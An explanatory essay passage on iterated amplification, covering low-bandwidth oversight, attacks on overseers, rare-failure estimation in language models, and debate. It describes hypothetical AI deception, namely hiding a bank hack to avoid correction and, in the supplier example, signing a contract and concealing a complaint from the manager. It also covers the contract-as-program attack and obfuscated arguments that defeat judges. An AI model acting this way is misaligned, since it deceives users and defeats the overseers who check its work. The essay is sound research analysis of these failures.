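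Saunders concluded that Christiano was relying mainly on low-bandwidth oversight for security. He warned that people could easily become overconfident by confusing it with high-bandwidth oversight. They might find amplification plausible because they were imagining a sensible person reading a whole document, then become more confident because Christiano believed it could work, even though his confidence was mostly about the low-bandwidth version. Christiano had not ruled out high-bandwidth oversight, since better ways of training models against their worst failures might make the final model secure even if its overseer was not.

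Saunders translated Christiano's two figures into approximate amounts of text and image.

| Type of message | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The estimate for typical English looks high, because it implies only about 2.6 bits per word. At the common estimate of roughly one bit per character, the range would be about 5 to 18 words.

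Ten words are enough for a threat, such as "We have your daughter. Tell them the file is clean." The finite set protects the overseer by restricting an attacker's choice, and keeping messages short is only one way to do this. A set containing long messages could still be safe if well-meaning people had written all of them, but even a set of two messages would be dangerous if one was an attack.

Once the set of questions is finite, the designers could in principle ask the human every question in advance and record the replies in a lookup table that could replace the human. Storing several replies to each question could preserve some of the human's randomness. Saunders inferred that anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. Christiano accepted a similar picture, describing an "impoverished overseer" who can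 answer only the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies could still become very capable despite the abilities they would lose.

One clear safety advantage of a table is that people can inspect it. Saunders later imagined a research team writing a table of 100 million (10⁸) entries, each with the sub-questions to ask and some simple code for combining the answers. In another version, the team writes a manual and a hired worker follows it, in effect acting as a compressed form of the table. The worker can understand a question with a typing error, though the team could also add misspelt questions to the table. Checking 10⁸ entries would be a huge job, but possible. With 10³⁰ entries, a billion people each checking one per second would need about 30 trillion years.

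### Counting tests and counting messages

Christiano uses 10⁸ as a number of random questions that testers could try, while Saunders reads it as the size of the set of messages an overseer may see.

Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more under µ. But 10⁸ random draws would not test all of those questions, since common ones would come up repeatedly. A question with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁸ has a 37% chance of never appearing.

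The difference matters more if the designers define the set by its format. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word messages, most of them odd pairs that no one would think to ask. Random draws from µ would miss nearly all of these pairs, so the testers would have to work through the full list of messages.

Any limit also has to cover everything a single copy reads. If each message comes from a set of 10⁸ possible messages, a copy that reads a question and three replies could see any of 10³² combinations, which is beyond the number that made Christiano feel unsafe. An attacker would not control all four messages directly, because other copies write the replies. But testing messages one at a time would not show that every combination is safe, and Christiano defined an attack as a sequence of messages.

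### Do random tests say anything about a chosen attack?

Random tests are usually a poor guide to what an adversary can do. For example, random sampling would almost never produce the exact alteration that makes an image classifier fail.

Christiano's argument avoids part of this problem. Suppose testers draw 10⁸ questions from µ and find no attacks. They can then be 95% confident that all attacks together make up less than 3 in 10⁸ of µ. No single attack can be more probable than all of them combined, so every attack must have at least 25 bits of complexity. If copies only read messages below 25 bits, then even an adversary who can choose any message in that range won't find one that works.

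Random sampling can therefore support a claim about adversaries, but only if the system reduces every input to pieces that simple. Ought's experiments with people did not come close to this. The organisers suggested 400 characters in 2018 and allowed 650 in 2019, or roughly 70 and 120 words, well above the 38 words that correspond to Christiano's unsafe figure.

The testers would also have to draw questions from the right distribution. Half of µ consists of sub-questions, including sub-questions of other sub-questions, and in meta-execution many of these would be little more than a few words and some pointers. People inventing test questions are unlikely to write ones like these. Christiano suggested mixing the tests with the collection of training data, which would help because working trees produce such questions naturally.

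Finally, the test depends on checkers noticing when an attack succeeds. If they missed half of all successful attacks at random, the guarantee would weaken by only one bit. But if a false argument convinced both the person being tested and the checkers, the checkers would record the answer as sound, and further sampling would not correct the mistake. The test is therefore better suited to finding obvious sabotage than the subtle persuasion that worries critics such as Dai.

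### Has anyone measured the threshold?

Nobody seems to have published a search for attacks on a person at near this scale. The closest research estimates how often language models do something harmful. This is easier because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, and it won't remember earlier attempts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this advantage to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing. A model that usually refuses a question may still give a harmful answer once in many attempts. The researchers measured the probability *p* of a harmful answer to each question in a small sample and converted it into a score, −log(−log *p*). Because the highest score in a sample tends to increase linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, the researchers could fit a line to the ten highest scores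 and extend it to predict the score of the most dangerous question in a much larger sample.

The team tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their tests of the most dangerous question, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Some forecasts extrapolated to about 1,000 times as many questions as were in the sample.

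An extension of that size would take Christiano's testers from 10⁸ questions to 10¹¹, still nineteen orders of magnitude short of 10³⁰. The forecasts also assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, so their results provide little evidence about an attacker who uses each failure to design the next attempt. For amplification, researchers could apply the method to a model standing in for the overseer, but not to the overseer, who would remember the question.

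*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested two ways to estimate probabilities that are too small for random sampling, using small models. One method searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having searched. The other fits a distribution to the scores that the model gives its possible outputs, and extends it to the rare case. Both did better than random sampling, and the search method did best. Wu and Hilton concluded that stronger guarantees about a model's worst behaviour would need new methods, partly because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure much more common.

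*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues work on this problem. It considers outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, a range that includes Christiano's figure of 10⁻⁸ and in which the paper regards plain sampling as infeasible. It discusses one of Wu and Hilton's methods, which separates the model's internal activity on each input into a part that favours the rare output and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs provide a million combinations. The estimate can be wrong if the two parts depend on each other. The rare event is also only the choice of one particular token (a word or piece of a word), and it would be much harder to recognise that an overseer has stopped being corrigible.

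The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, hopes to avoid sampling by estimating the probability of rare bad behaviour from a model's weights. This could eventually help with a model that imitates the overseer, but not with the human overseer. ARC says it still needs a way to handle real-world distributions, which researchers often know only through a large number of examples. Christiano's µ has the same difficulty, since he described how a person might draw questions from it but gave no way to calculate the probability of any particular question.

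## What is lost when no one sees the whole question?

Keeping messages short may protect the overseer, but it also stops the overseer from using much of what they know. Wei Dai made this objection in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), which won $5,000 in Christiano's contest. His main example was translation.

A good translator has learned from thousands of sentences but can't write down most of that knowledge. Dai compared it to the weights deep inside a neural network, which are useful only when the network receives the kind of input it was trained on. For a translator, that input is a whole sentence in its context.

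In the French sentence "L'avocat n'est pas mûr", *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado", and *mûr* can mean "ripe" or, when describing a person, "mature". A translator who hears this in a kitchen will say "The avocado isn't ripe" without noticing the ambiguity. If one copy sees only *avocat* and another sees only *mûr*, neither can tell which meaning is right. The group will translate the sentence correctly only if some copy thinks to ask for all the possible meanings and compare how well they fit together.

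In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano credits the example to Dai and agrees that some human abilities can't be divided, because a person may be able to access what they have learned only by using it.

### From sentences to requests

Dai argued that helping someone depends on the same kind of hidden knowledge. When he tries to be corrigible, he builds a picture of the user from the available information and his general knowledge of people, and uses it to interpret the request. Then he looks for an action that respects the request and the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. He can't observe how he does most of this.

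Suppose a manager tells an amplified system to clear out the old customer files before Friday's audit. An experienced assistant would probably ask whether the auditors will want to see those files. A system that divides the request might ask which files are old, how to delete them and how long that will take. Even if every copy answered honestly and correctly, the company could lose files it needed.

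A more careful group would also ask whether the manager might regret the deletion. But Dai pointed out that someone with a shallow understanding of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous, so they don't know when to ask. He expected that splitting questions into small pieces would produce an overseer who takes requests too literally and doesn't realise it.

An overseer who reads large pieces of a question can apply common sense to them, but something in those pieces may corrupt the overseer. Small pieces are safer to read but leave out the context that common sense needs. In the discussion below the post, Saunders said he was uncertain whether any compromise would be safe enough and still provide enough context.

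### The impoverished overseer

Christiano proposed dividing tasks anyway and accepting the loss. Translations would get worse as amplification continued, and the system might eventually have no knowledge of French and could only suggest consulting a dictionary. The result would be the "impoverished overseer", limited to the most common questions.

He hoped that this overseer would still be universal, meaning that enough copies, suitably combined, could reach any level of ability. Even a universal group can lack facts, though. It couldn't work out by reasoning alone that *avocat* can mean "avocado", so it would have to learn this from a dictionary, a collection of translated texts or a human translator. Distillation could then preserve what the group had learned. The copies could start without knowing French if they were good at deciding which sources to consult and how far to trust them.

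Dai replied that if the copies contribute little except the ability to carry out literal instructions, it is unclear why amplification is better than training a model directly on the outside sources. Dai also argued that the outside humans can be corrupted. A translator who reads a whole document may fall for an argument in it and return a corrupted translation, but showing the translator only fragments prevents them from using the skill that the system needs.

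Christiano conceded that consulting outsiders has its own risks, and claimed only to have separated this problem from that of training the agent. The separation helps because the system can treat a translator's answer as evidence from a doubtful source, which it can't do with its overseer's answers because it trains on them. But the system would still have to judge the translator's work without knowing French.

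### Translating phrase by phrase

Christiano also thought the copies could recover more of the lost skill than Dai expected. He sketched a method in which they first work out what the source text means and then express it in the other language. The copies divide a sentence in two at every possible place and list the plausible meanings of each part. For each pair of meanings, they ask what the two would mean together and how likely someone would be to say that. This should work for the avocado example, since people discuss unripe avocados more often than immature lawyers.

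Dai asked Christiano to try an English sentence with a subtle ambiguity: "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still for more than ..." One way to divide it is after "class". Christiano showed roughly how the copies would reach the obvious reading. He thought they would need a much deeper search, perhaps through a large database of sentences, to reach a second reading, in which the undisciplined children tended to be unable to sit still.

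He did not work through the whole tree because it grows exponentially. If the copies split a twenty-word sentence at each of the 19 gaps between words, then split every part the same way, they ask 3¹⁹ questions (more than a billion) about only 210 different phrases. Distillation could remove most of this repetition, but nobody could check such a tree by hand.

Dai then asked how the system would learn from a bad translation. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. In meta-execution, the mistake could be anywhere in the two large subtrees that judged the two readings. A programmer would look through the intermediate results for one that seemed wrong, but this requires the intuition about language that the copies can't use.

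Saunders suggested starting from the correct answer and working backwards, asking at each step how the sub-answers should have been different. Christiano expected instead to add the mistake to a store of past experience that the system could consult in later decisions. Neither of them worked out the details. Dai later wrote, in the comments on Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), that researchers badly needed fully worked examples of meta-execution. Their absence seriously weakens Christiano's case, since much of the disagreement is about whether these trees would work at all.

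### When the system misunderstands its user

Christiano's other reply was that many of these mistakes are failures of competence, not intent. Dai imagined asking an AI to make him money. The AI does not know that he would consider it wrong to hack into his bank, so it does this without being detected. Christiano said this was not incorrigible, but would be if the AI hid the hack because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it.

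Christiano wanted a core way of reasoning that never works against the user and becomes more competent as the system grows. He did not expect it to be good at understanding users or noticing ambiguity at first. It only had to be competent enough to stay in the "basin of attraction", where a roughly corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible. He thought an error like the bank hack would be easy to avoid and would not push the system out of the basin.

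In response, Dai added a note to his post saying that he had not used "corrigibility" quite as Christiano did. He had taken Christiano's earlier description, which included helping users clarify their preferences, to require an almost human ability to understand them. Christiano explained that he meant helping as well as the agent could, however limited its ability. He called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

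The weaker requirement is easier to meet, but meeting it guarantees less. Dai argued that an AI with a poor understanding of its users would have to refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano was not convinced that such an AI would be more dangerous than a human assistant, because understanding users is only one of many factors in how dangerous an assistant is.

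Saunders disagreed with Christiano about the bank. He thought the AI had pursued a rough guess about the user's values too hard and failed to ask for clarification, which he counted as a failure of intent. An overseer could learn to avoid this without understanding the particular user any better. Christiano made the related point elsewhere in the discussion that simple arguments about irreversibility and resource use are often enough to show that a decision is important.

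This is probably the best answer to Dai's objection. "Would this destroy something we can't restore?" is short enough for a low-bandwidth overseer, and asking it would have saved the customer files. But it would not help with harms that don't look drastic, such as a letter that offends an important customer.

### Pointy ears and similar faces

Christiano found a way to divide image recognition into smaller steps that made him more optimistic, although the task seems as hard to divide as translating a sentence. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* quotes his account of a game he had played three times, inspired by AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving's work on debate. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what an image shows. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then support the claim about the ears by saying that two lines meeting at a 60-degree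 angle roughly separate the left ear from the background. If the debaters eventually disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel.

Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. An amplified system could then follow the same chain of claims in reverse, building up from pixels to ears to a cat, without any copy needing to see the whole picture.

Dai replied that this works only when people can explain the difference between the categories. Most people can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike, but they often can't say how the faces differ. An honest debater would know whose face it was but have no simpler claim to offer as proof. The debaters could perhaps measure the faces and find a difference, but they would be inventing a new method instead of using the skill they already had.

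Even telling cats from dogs was difficult in practice. One person who won several rounds of a similar game found it almost impossible to prove with a single pixel that an animal had whiskers. Debaters who agreed about every pixel could still disagree about what the pixels showed.

OpenAI tested a simpler version with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels chosen by two artificial debaters. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later attempt to improve on the experiment, notes that the original compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels. A fairer test would also include a single adviser who chooses the pixels. Even with that comparison, digits would provide little evidence about similar faces, because people can describe how a 3 differs from an 8.

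### Working out how to reason first

Saunders concluded that low-bandwidth oversight changes what the AI learns from people. A high-bandwidth overseer can pass on habits of thought they could never explain. With a low-bandwidth overseer, people must first work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI then learns from the result.

The designers therefore have to do a lot of difficult work before training starts. They need a way to divide tasks into tiny pieces that keeps the system both capable and corrigible, which requires a clearer definition of corrigibility than anyone had in 2018. They also need an explicit method for approaching philosophical questions, whereas a sensible high-bandwidth overseer might be able to handle such questions as they came up.

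Dai wondered why such a system would need people at all. If the overseers are "human transistors" carrying out mechanical steps, the designers could write a computer program instead. Christiano gave two reasons to keep amplification. A program might work but be exponentially slow, in which case amplification could produce a fast approximation. And a person who sees only small inputs is still much more flexible than any program written by hand. If amplification worked well, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core of reasoning that people understood, and a 50% chance that it would use a messier one learned from humans.

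Explicit reasoning isn't always worse than intuition. One commenter on Saunders's post expected it to do better on many problems if the system had a large enough budget, and thought it would also be easier to predict. Dai replied that low-bandwidth oversight forces people to reason explicitly even when they think their intuition is better.

Dai also suggested a compromise in which a high-bandwidth system designs the core of reasoning for a low-bandwidth one. Another commenter objected that a corrupted designer could hide an attack in the core, and that this attack might then corrupt the people checking the core. The compromise might still work if the high-bandwidth system could finish the core early enough. For example, a tree of 10¹⁵ copies might be large enough to design the core but small enough to avoid the attack that a tree of 10²⁰ would probably encounter.

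### Competing with systems that read the whole question

Christiano wanted aligned AI to perform about as well as the unsafe alternatives, because otherwise people would have a strong incentive to use those instead. Dai argued that dividing tasks finely would make this impossible. A less cautious developer could run iterated amplification with larger pieces and keep the human skills that Christiano's version gives up.

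Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular techniques, mainly reinforcement learning. An agent that learns to translate by trial and error doesn't begin with a human translator's intuition either, so an amplified system would only need to find whatever the agent finds. He regarded learning from human experts as a separate problem, because the experts might be a source of harmful behaviour. This makes his technical goal more manageable, but it doesn't remove the commercial pressure, because customers choosing between translation services will care about the translations, whatever technique produced them.

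Dai doubted that the scheme could match even reinforcement learning. To translate in small steps, it might first have to learn linguistics, which could be harder for a model than learning to translate directly from pairs of sentences. Similarly, a network might learn to predict a property of a molecule from measurements, while a system that reasons in explicit steps might have to simulate quantum mechanics.

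Christiano accepted the constraint that learning all the sub-tasks can't be much harder than learning the original task. He did not think the system would have to simulate quantum mechanics, since it could use the same patterns as the other agent. If a pattern works but nobody can explain it, the designers would need a separate argument that using it is safe. Allowing such patterns makes it easier to compete, but it brings back judgments that nobody can break into smaller steps.

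### What Ought's volunteers could do in pieces

Ought's experiments give some idea of how much ability people lose when they divide a task. In the 2018 reading sessions, groups were at least six times slower than one person working alone. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but it thought the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

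*Solving math problems by relay* describes the parallel experiment with programming puzzles and concludes that taking turns was less efficient than one person working alone. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Progress was easier when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. A person can write such a test without understanding the puzzle, but somebody has to understand the puzzle well enough to see that the test would help.

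An organiser of the relay said there was not much to conclude about the larger question.

In 2019 Ought switched from having people divide a task to having them divide the work of checking an answer. Ought reasoned that if an expert can already produce good answers, the system should use that ability as it is. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. This partly solves Dai's problem, because the translator can read the whole sentence and the copies only have to judge the translation.

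A system that checks claims in pieces can also reject true ones. In the 2020 film-review experiment, the system rejected more than half of the true claims even under the most favourable settings. In some cases the evidence was spread through the text. Ought gives the example of a paragraph describing a woman's string of small humiliations, which leaves the reader with a good impression of the film although no single sentence reveals much about its quality.

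The judges also had trouble noticing missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could respond only with quotations, which could not show that evidence was absent. Under a less sceptical rule, the system accepted nine false claims, and the judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

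Dai's argument would predict these kinds of loss, though some had simpler causes. Under the same rule, the system rejected 12 true claims, and mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed substantially to eight of these rejections. Ought expected larger trees and written explanations from the second expert to help, but had not tested either. Dai later commented on the announcement by Evans, one of the researchers, asking what had happened to the project and what this implied for similar approaches. He did not find the results very conclusive.

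### Dividing tasks for language models

Ought also trained GPT-2, an early language model, to divide questions. One set of questions required combining several facts, such as which role in *Finding Nemo* went to the actress who had played Martha Alston. The model broke each question into parts, looked up the answers on Google and combined them, and got about 30% right. In a second test, it had to plan numerical estimates, such as finding the number of cells in a tiny frog by dividing the frog's volume by a cell's volume. Its steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak evidence that the approach was promising, and modern models are far more capable.

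Recent puzzle experiments suggest that splitting a problem works well when each piece contains everything the model needs, as in the million-step Tower of Hanoi. Splitting can also help by hiding a model's earlier mistakes from it, as Sinha and colleagues found.

Checkers Jumping was less suited to being solved one move at a time. Pushkin and Abbé's model got some moves wrong in isolation, but those moves were easier for it as part of a longer sequence. The model had the same rules and current position either way, so isolating the moves took away something useful even though no information was missing.

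These puzzles have fixed rules and exact answers, which makes them much easier to divide than a request from a person. In the Tower of Hanoi test, the researchers also gave the model a complete strategy, so they had already done the explicit reasoning that Saunders thought low-bandwidth oversight would require. Nobody in the 2018 discussion could offer a comparable strategy for working out what a user would object to.

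## Can the whole system be attacked when no single part can?

Even if every piece of a question is harmless and every copy answers honestly, the copies together can do something none of them would have agreed to. Similarly, several clerks can each process one form correctly and together evict the wrong family. The combined answers can therefore harm the user even when splitting the question into small pieces protects each copy from what it reads.

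### Good people operating a machine

In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese works in a room that can hold a conversation in Chinese. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky argues that if the room can understand what the man doesn't, it can also lack his good character. When the room orders a meal, the man's tastes make no difference, because he doesn't know that the symbols are an order.

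Yudkowsky then imagines training kind and moral people to operate the parts of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program by reading and writing one symbol at a time. Their kindness has no effect on the program. Letting them break the rules for reasons of conscience doesn't help, because none of them can tell which symbol would prevent a harm. Yudkowsky thinks a person's values normally govern only what that person understands.

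Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. Training goes faster if it uses information about how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. The full table of these changes, the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a table of a trillion entries. The method extracts the useful information without writing out the table. Yudkowsky chose it because it has no obvious everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use it in a design.

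The copies he had in mind start out knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of the day, and then stop. If a huge group of them invented Hessian-free optimisation, he could only picture them carrying out the steps of a program cleverer than they were, like a dog trained to work a machine. They couldn't judge whether the system was using its invention for good or evil.

Christiano replied that specific optimisation pressures in a system cause misalignment. A payroll program doesn't become harmful to the staff just because the clerks who run it can't follow the code. On this view, the designers have to keep harmful searches out of the tree, but they don't have to make every copy understand everything.

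He accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected that even people working in short shifts would eventually reach good enough answers. The experiments he proposed couldn't use Hessian-free optimisation itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

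Christiano answers the claim that a group must be dangerous if its members don't understand what it is doing, but his reply is weaker on how to tell whether a particular group is safe. Someone has to recognise a harmful search when it starts, and the tree is designed to keep its members from seeing much of what the others are doing.

### A letter that works as a program

Eric Langlois's entry to Christiano's 2018 contest described such an attack. Meta-execution can represent any computer program. One pointer could hold the tape of a Turing machine and another the current position on it, while copies look up and apply the rules. Some group of copies could therefore run any program it received as input.

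A group trained to be helpful might not do this. But Langlois pointed out that computer systems often become able to run any program by accident, and suspected that a group flexible enough to answer general questions would too.

This might happen through an ordinary contract. Clause 12 defines "the fee" by reference to clause 7. Under clause 7, the reader takes the figure in the schedule and, if it is above a certain limit, reduces it and applies clause 12 again. A copy helping to interpret the contract will follow these instructions, because that is how people read contracts. References, conditions and repetition are most of what a programming language needs, so an attacker could write clauses that compute something quite different from a fee. The copies would carry out that computation step by step, each acting honestly.

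Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, a way of attacking software. Many computers block code that arrives disguised as data, so the attacker instead sends a list of places in the software already on the machine. The computer then runs the short, legitimate fragments of code at those places in the attacker's order. In an amplified system, the fragments would be the copies' own helpful habits, and each message could be simple enough to pass any test for attacks on a single copy.

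Running a program is harmless in itself, since a person can work through one with pencil and paper and still regard the result as marks on a page. The attack succeeds only if the group adopts the result as its own answer or acts on it. The copies could try to prevent this by labelling everything they derive from the contract as the contract's claim, but they would have to keep the label attached through thousands of steps. A copy that receives "add #4 to #5" can't tell where the two numbers came from unless another copy has told it. Limiting the number of steps doesn't solve the problem either, because a budget of a billion operations is enough to run a long program.

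Langlois added a further point from William Saunders to the entry. The designers might have to accept that the system can run any program, and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or rarely work. Giving each copy only a small piece of the input could then make matters worse. Someone who reads the whole contract may notice that its clauses are circular and that no lawyer would write it that way. A copy that sees only "if #3 is greater than #4, use #5" has no reason to be suspicious. The system could lose as much security as its individual copies gain.

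This argument was the first of two in the entry, and the one that won the prize. The prize results describe it as an "intuition pump", which seems about right. Langlois showed that such an attack is possible in principle. But Christiano defines security by how hard an attack is to find, and nobody has measured how hard it is to find an input of this kind.

### Two innocent questions

A system can also go wrong without an attacker. Christiano gives the example of a group that asks what the user wants, then asks which behaviour would be best according to those values.

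Suppose a manager wants help choosing a supplier. The copy that answers the first question says the manager wants cheap parts delivered on time. The copy that answers the second compares three courses of action.

| Course of action | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|
| Recommend the best supplier and let the manager decide | $40,000 |
| Sign the contract immediately on the manager's behalf | $50,000 |
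| Sign it and hide a complaint about the supplier, so that the manager doesn't cancel | $55,000 |

The third wins. The first saves less because the manager might hesitate or choose someone else. Both copies answered truthfully, and neither tried to deceive the manager. But the group has turned a rough description of the manager's wishes into a target, and the manager's freedom to disagree is now an obstacle to reaching it.

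Adding "the manager wants to stay informed" to the description would fix this case but not the next one, because an overseer answering the second question would consider only what the description includes. An overseer who understood the danger would instead ask, for example, what the manager would want to know before anyone signs.

Christiano's proposed fix was for the overseer to avoid steps that introduce this kind of optimisation. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage this already, but he was mostly relying on progress on the open problem of which kinds of optimisation are dangerous. Meta-execution also makes the rule harder to follow, because a copy that asks "Which of the actions in #2 scores highest on #1?" can't tell from the question whether the search is dangerous or as harmless as finding the cheapest train ticket.

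Christiano identified a second way a group of corrigible copies could go wrong. Patterns that make copies repeat them will spread through the tree, as chain letters do, and some might eventually develop into something that pursues its own goals. The risk grows with the size of the tree. An idealised HCH might contain 10¹⁰⁰ people, and selection among the ideas passing between them could be far stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. He thought reliability and security amplification could probably deal with this if designers applied them to whole groups as well as individuals, but he found the subject complicated and confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

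A forum commenter distinguished adversarial examples, which may never turn up unless somebody searches for them, from self-reinforcing patterns, which a group of people can fall into without outside help. But a change to how the system works is more likely to remove such a pattern than to remove an adversarial example.

### Asking the tree to inspect itself

In a later note, Christiano says that meta-execution can't work on its own, but he gives no reason and does not seem to have published one elsewhere. Two likely candidates are Langlois's argument and the two-question example, which shows that dividing the input does nothing to stop the copies from building a harmful optimiser themselves.

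His next idea was to have the system check its own reasoning. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) introduces "ascription universality", a stricter property than ordinary universality, which means that a group can reach any level of ability. The stricter property is meant to capture the idea that a system is better informed than any given simpler computation. Roughly, if we heard the system's answer and also learned what the simpler computation believed, we would always defer to the system. Christiano thought that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depended on whether HCH has this property.

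In *Universality and consequentialism within HCH* (2019), he used the property to look for harmful computation inside the tree. If a program hidden in a contract is steering the copies towards opening a server, then in some sense it "knows" why its messages will have that effect. A universal system would know this too and could refuse to pass on the result. The check works like this:

1. The tree answers a question and keeps a record of its work.
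2. A second tree, treating the record as untrustworthy, looks for the best argument that something in it is harmful.
3. The second tree decides whether that argument is good enough to reject the record.
4. The system runs the check three times and takes a majority vote. If the vote goes against the record, the system returns a special symbol in place of the answer.

The second tree's answers go through the same kind of check. Voting should work better here than in ordinary reliability amplification, because "Is there a problem?" has only two possible answers, so good copies can't split their votes among many different ones.

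The arithmetic is similar too. Let ε be the chance that a tree goes wrong at random, and suppose that a check needs *k* times as much work and so goes wrong *k* times as often. The chance that at least two of three independent checks fail is about 3(*k*ε)². If ε is one in a million and *k* is 100, this is about one in 33 million. If *k* is 1,000, it is three in a million, which is worse than having no check. A check therefore helps only if it takes little enough work, and the limit depends on how reliable the tree is.

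Inputs that make the tree fail every time are harder to handle. Christiano seems to have hoped that only a small part of the computation would be harmful, and that a tree too small to run the harmful part could still detect it. Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal, didn't fully understand it and wanted a concrete example of harmful optimisation arising among people who see only safe inputs. He also noted that the definition of universality doesn't exclude a system whose arguments are wrong but convincing enough that we trust it.

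The check also works only if the second tree can find whatever is wrong with the record. Experiments with human debaters soon gave reason to doubt that it could.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate inspired Christiano's game with the cat picture. Like amplification, it depends on a person being able to trust a huge tree of reasoning after looking at only a few branches.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but knew too little physics to answer the questions themselves. The researchers found ways to stop several kinds of cheating, including evasive answers and changing the meaning of a word partway through a debate. But they couldn't stop "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate,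 even though both know the conclusion is false.

They give a recipe for building one. Take a false claim, such as "The intruder never reached the customer database." Choose a related statement that is about 50% likely to be true, perhaps "The intruder left before midnight." Then make two claims:

- The intruder left before midnight.
- If the intruder left before midnight, the intruder never reached the database.

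Suppose someone splits a claim into two claims, exactly one of which is false, but nobody knows which. Splitting both in the same way gives four claims, one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which every step checked so far has been fine. An expert may feel that one argument takes an unnatural route, but this feeling often comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify to a layperson.

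Amplification has an equivalent problem. The discussion below the post explains that a tree can divide a question into sub-questions that the model can't answer, and that one can't always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it. In the example above, a well-calibrated copy that looks at any one of the 1,024 claims will report that it is 99.9% likely to be true. If the overseer treats each report as a "yes", the false conclusion looks certain. If the overseer multiplies the probabilities as if they were independent, the conclusion gets a probability of about 37%. The correct probability is zero, even though no copy has been corrupted or made a mistake.

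Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely on such an argument only if they could find its flaws by checking random parts of it. The argument has to be short enough to check, or robust enough that it fails only if it contains many errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified this way. This was a substantial retreat from the earlier hope that debate or amplification could verify anything supported by an argument that people can follow step by step, however long.

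Writing out the whole argument would avoid the problem, but it is often impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation that is short for an AI can become far too long when every step has to be clear to a human. For example, if the length grew with the cube of the number of steps, a 1,000-step computation would become a billion-step argument.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

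*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents the most developed response to obfuscated arguments. Its protocol no longer requires the honest side to locate the error. A prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches one that a human can judge.

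If Alice defends the false claim about the intruder, Bob can reject the conclusion without knowing which of the 1,024 steps is wrong, by giving every step a slightly reduced probability. To win, Alice has to identify a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the error is either, so she does no better than chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find suitable probabilities using not much more computation than Alice.

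If Alice's claim is true and Bob denies it, he has to be noticeably wrong about at least one of the smaller claims. Alice follows his error into smaller and smaller claims until he corrects himself or the human judge corrects him. In the version the team described in 2025, each round is worth more than all the earlier rounds combined. If every round is worth three times the one before, the fourth is worth 27 points and the first three total 13. Alice therefore ends up ahead on points whenever Bob finally has to tell the truth.

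This second guarantee requires Alice's argument to be "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the main one. Ten independent witnesses who all saw the intruder leave make a stable argument, because the conclusion would still be well supported if one or two of them were mistaken, but a proof in which every step is essential is not stable. One commenter's example of an unstable question was whether the largest human being is a man. If men are even slightly more likely than women to be the larger of a random pair, the answer is almost certainly yes, and if they are slightly less likely, it is almost certainly no.

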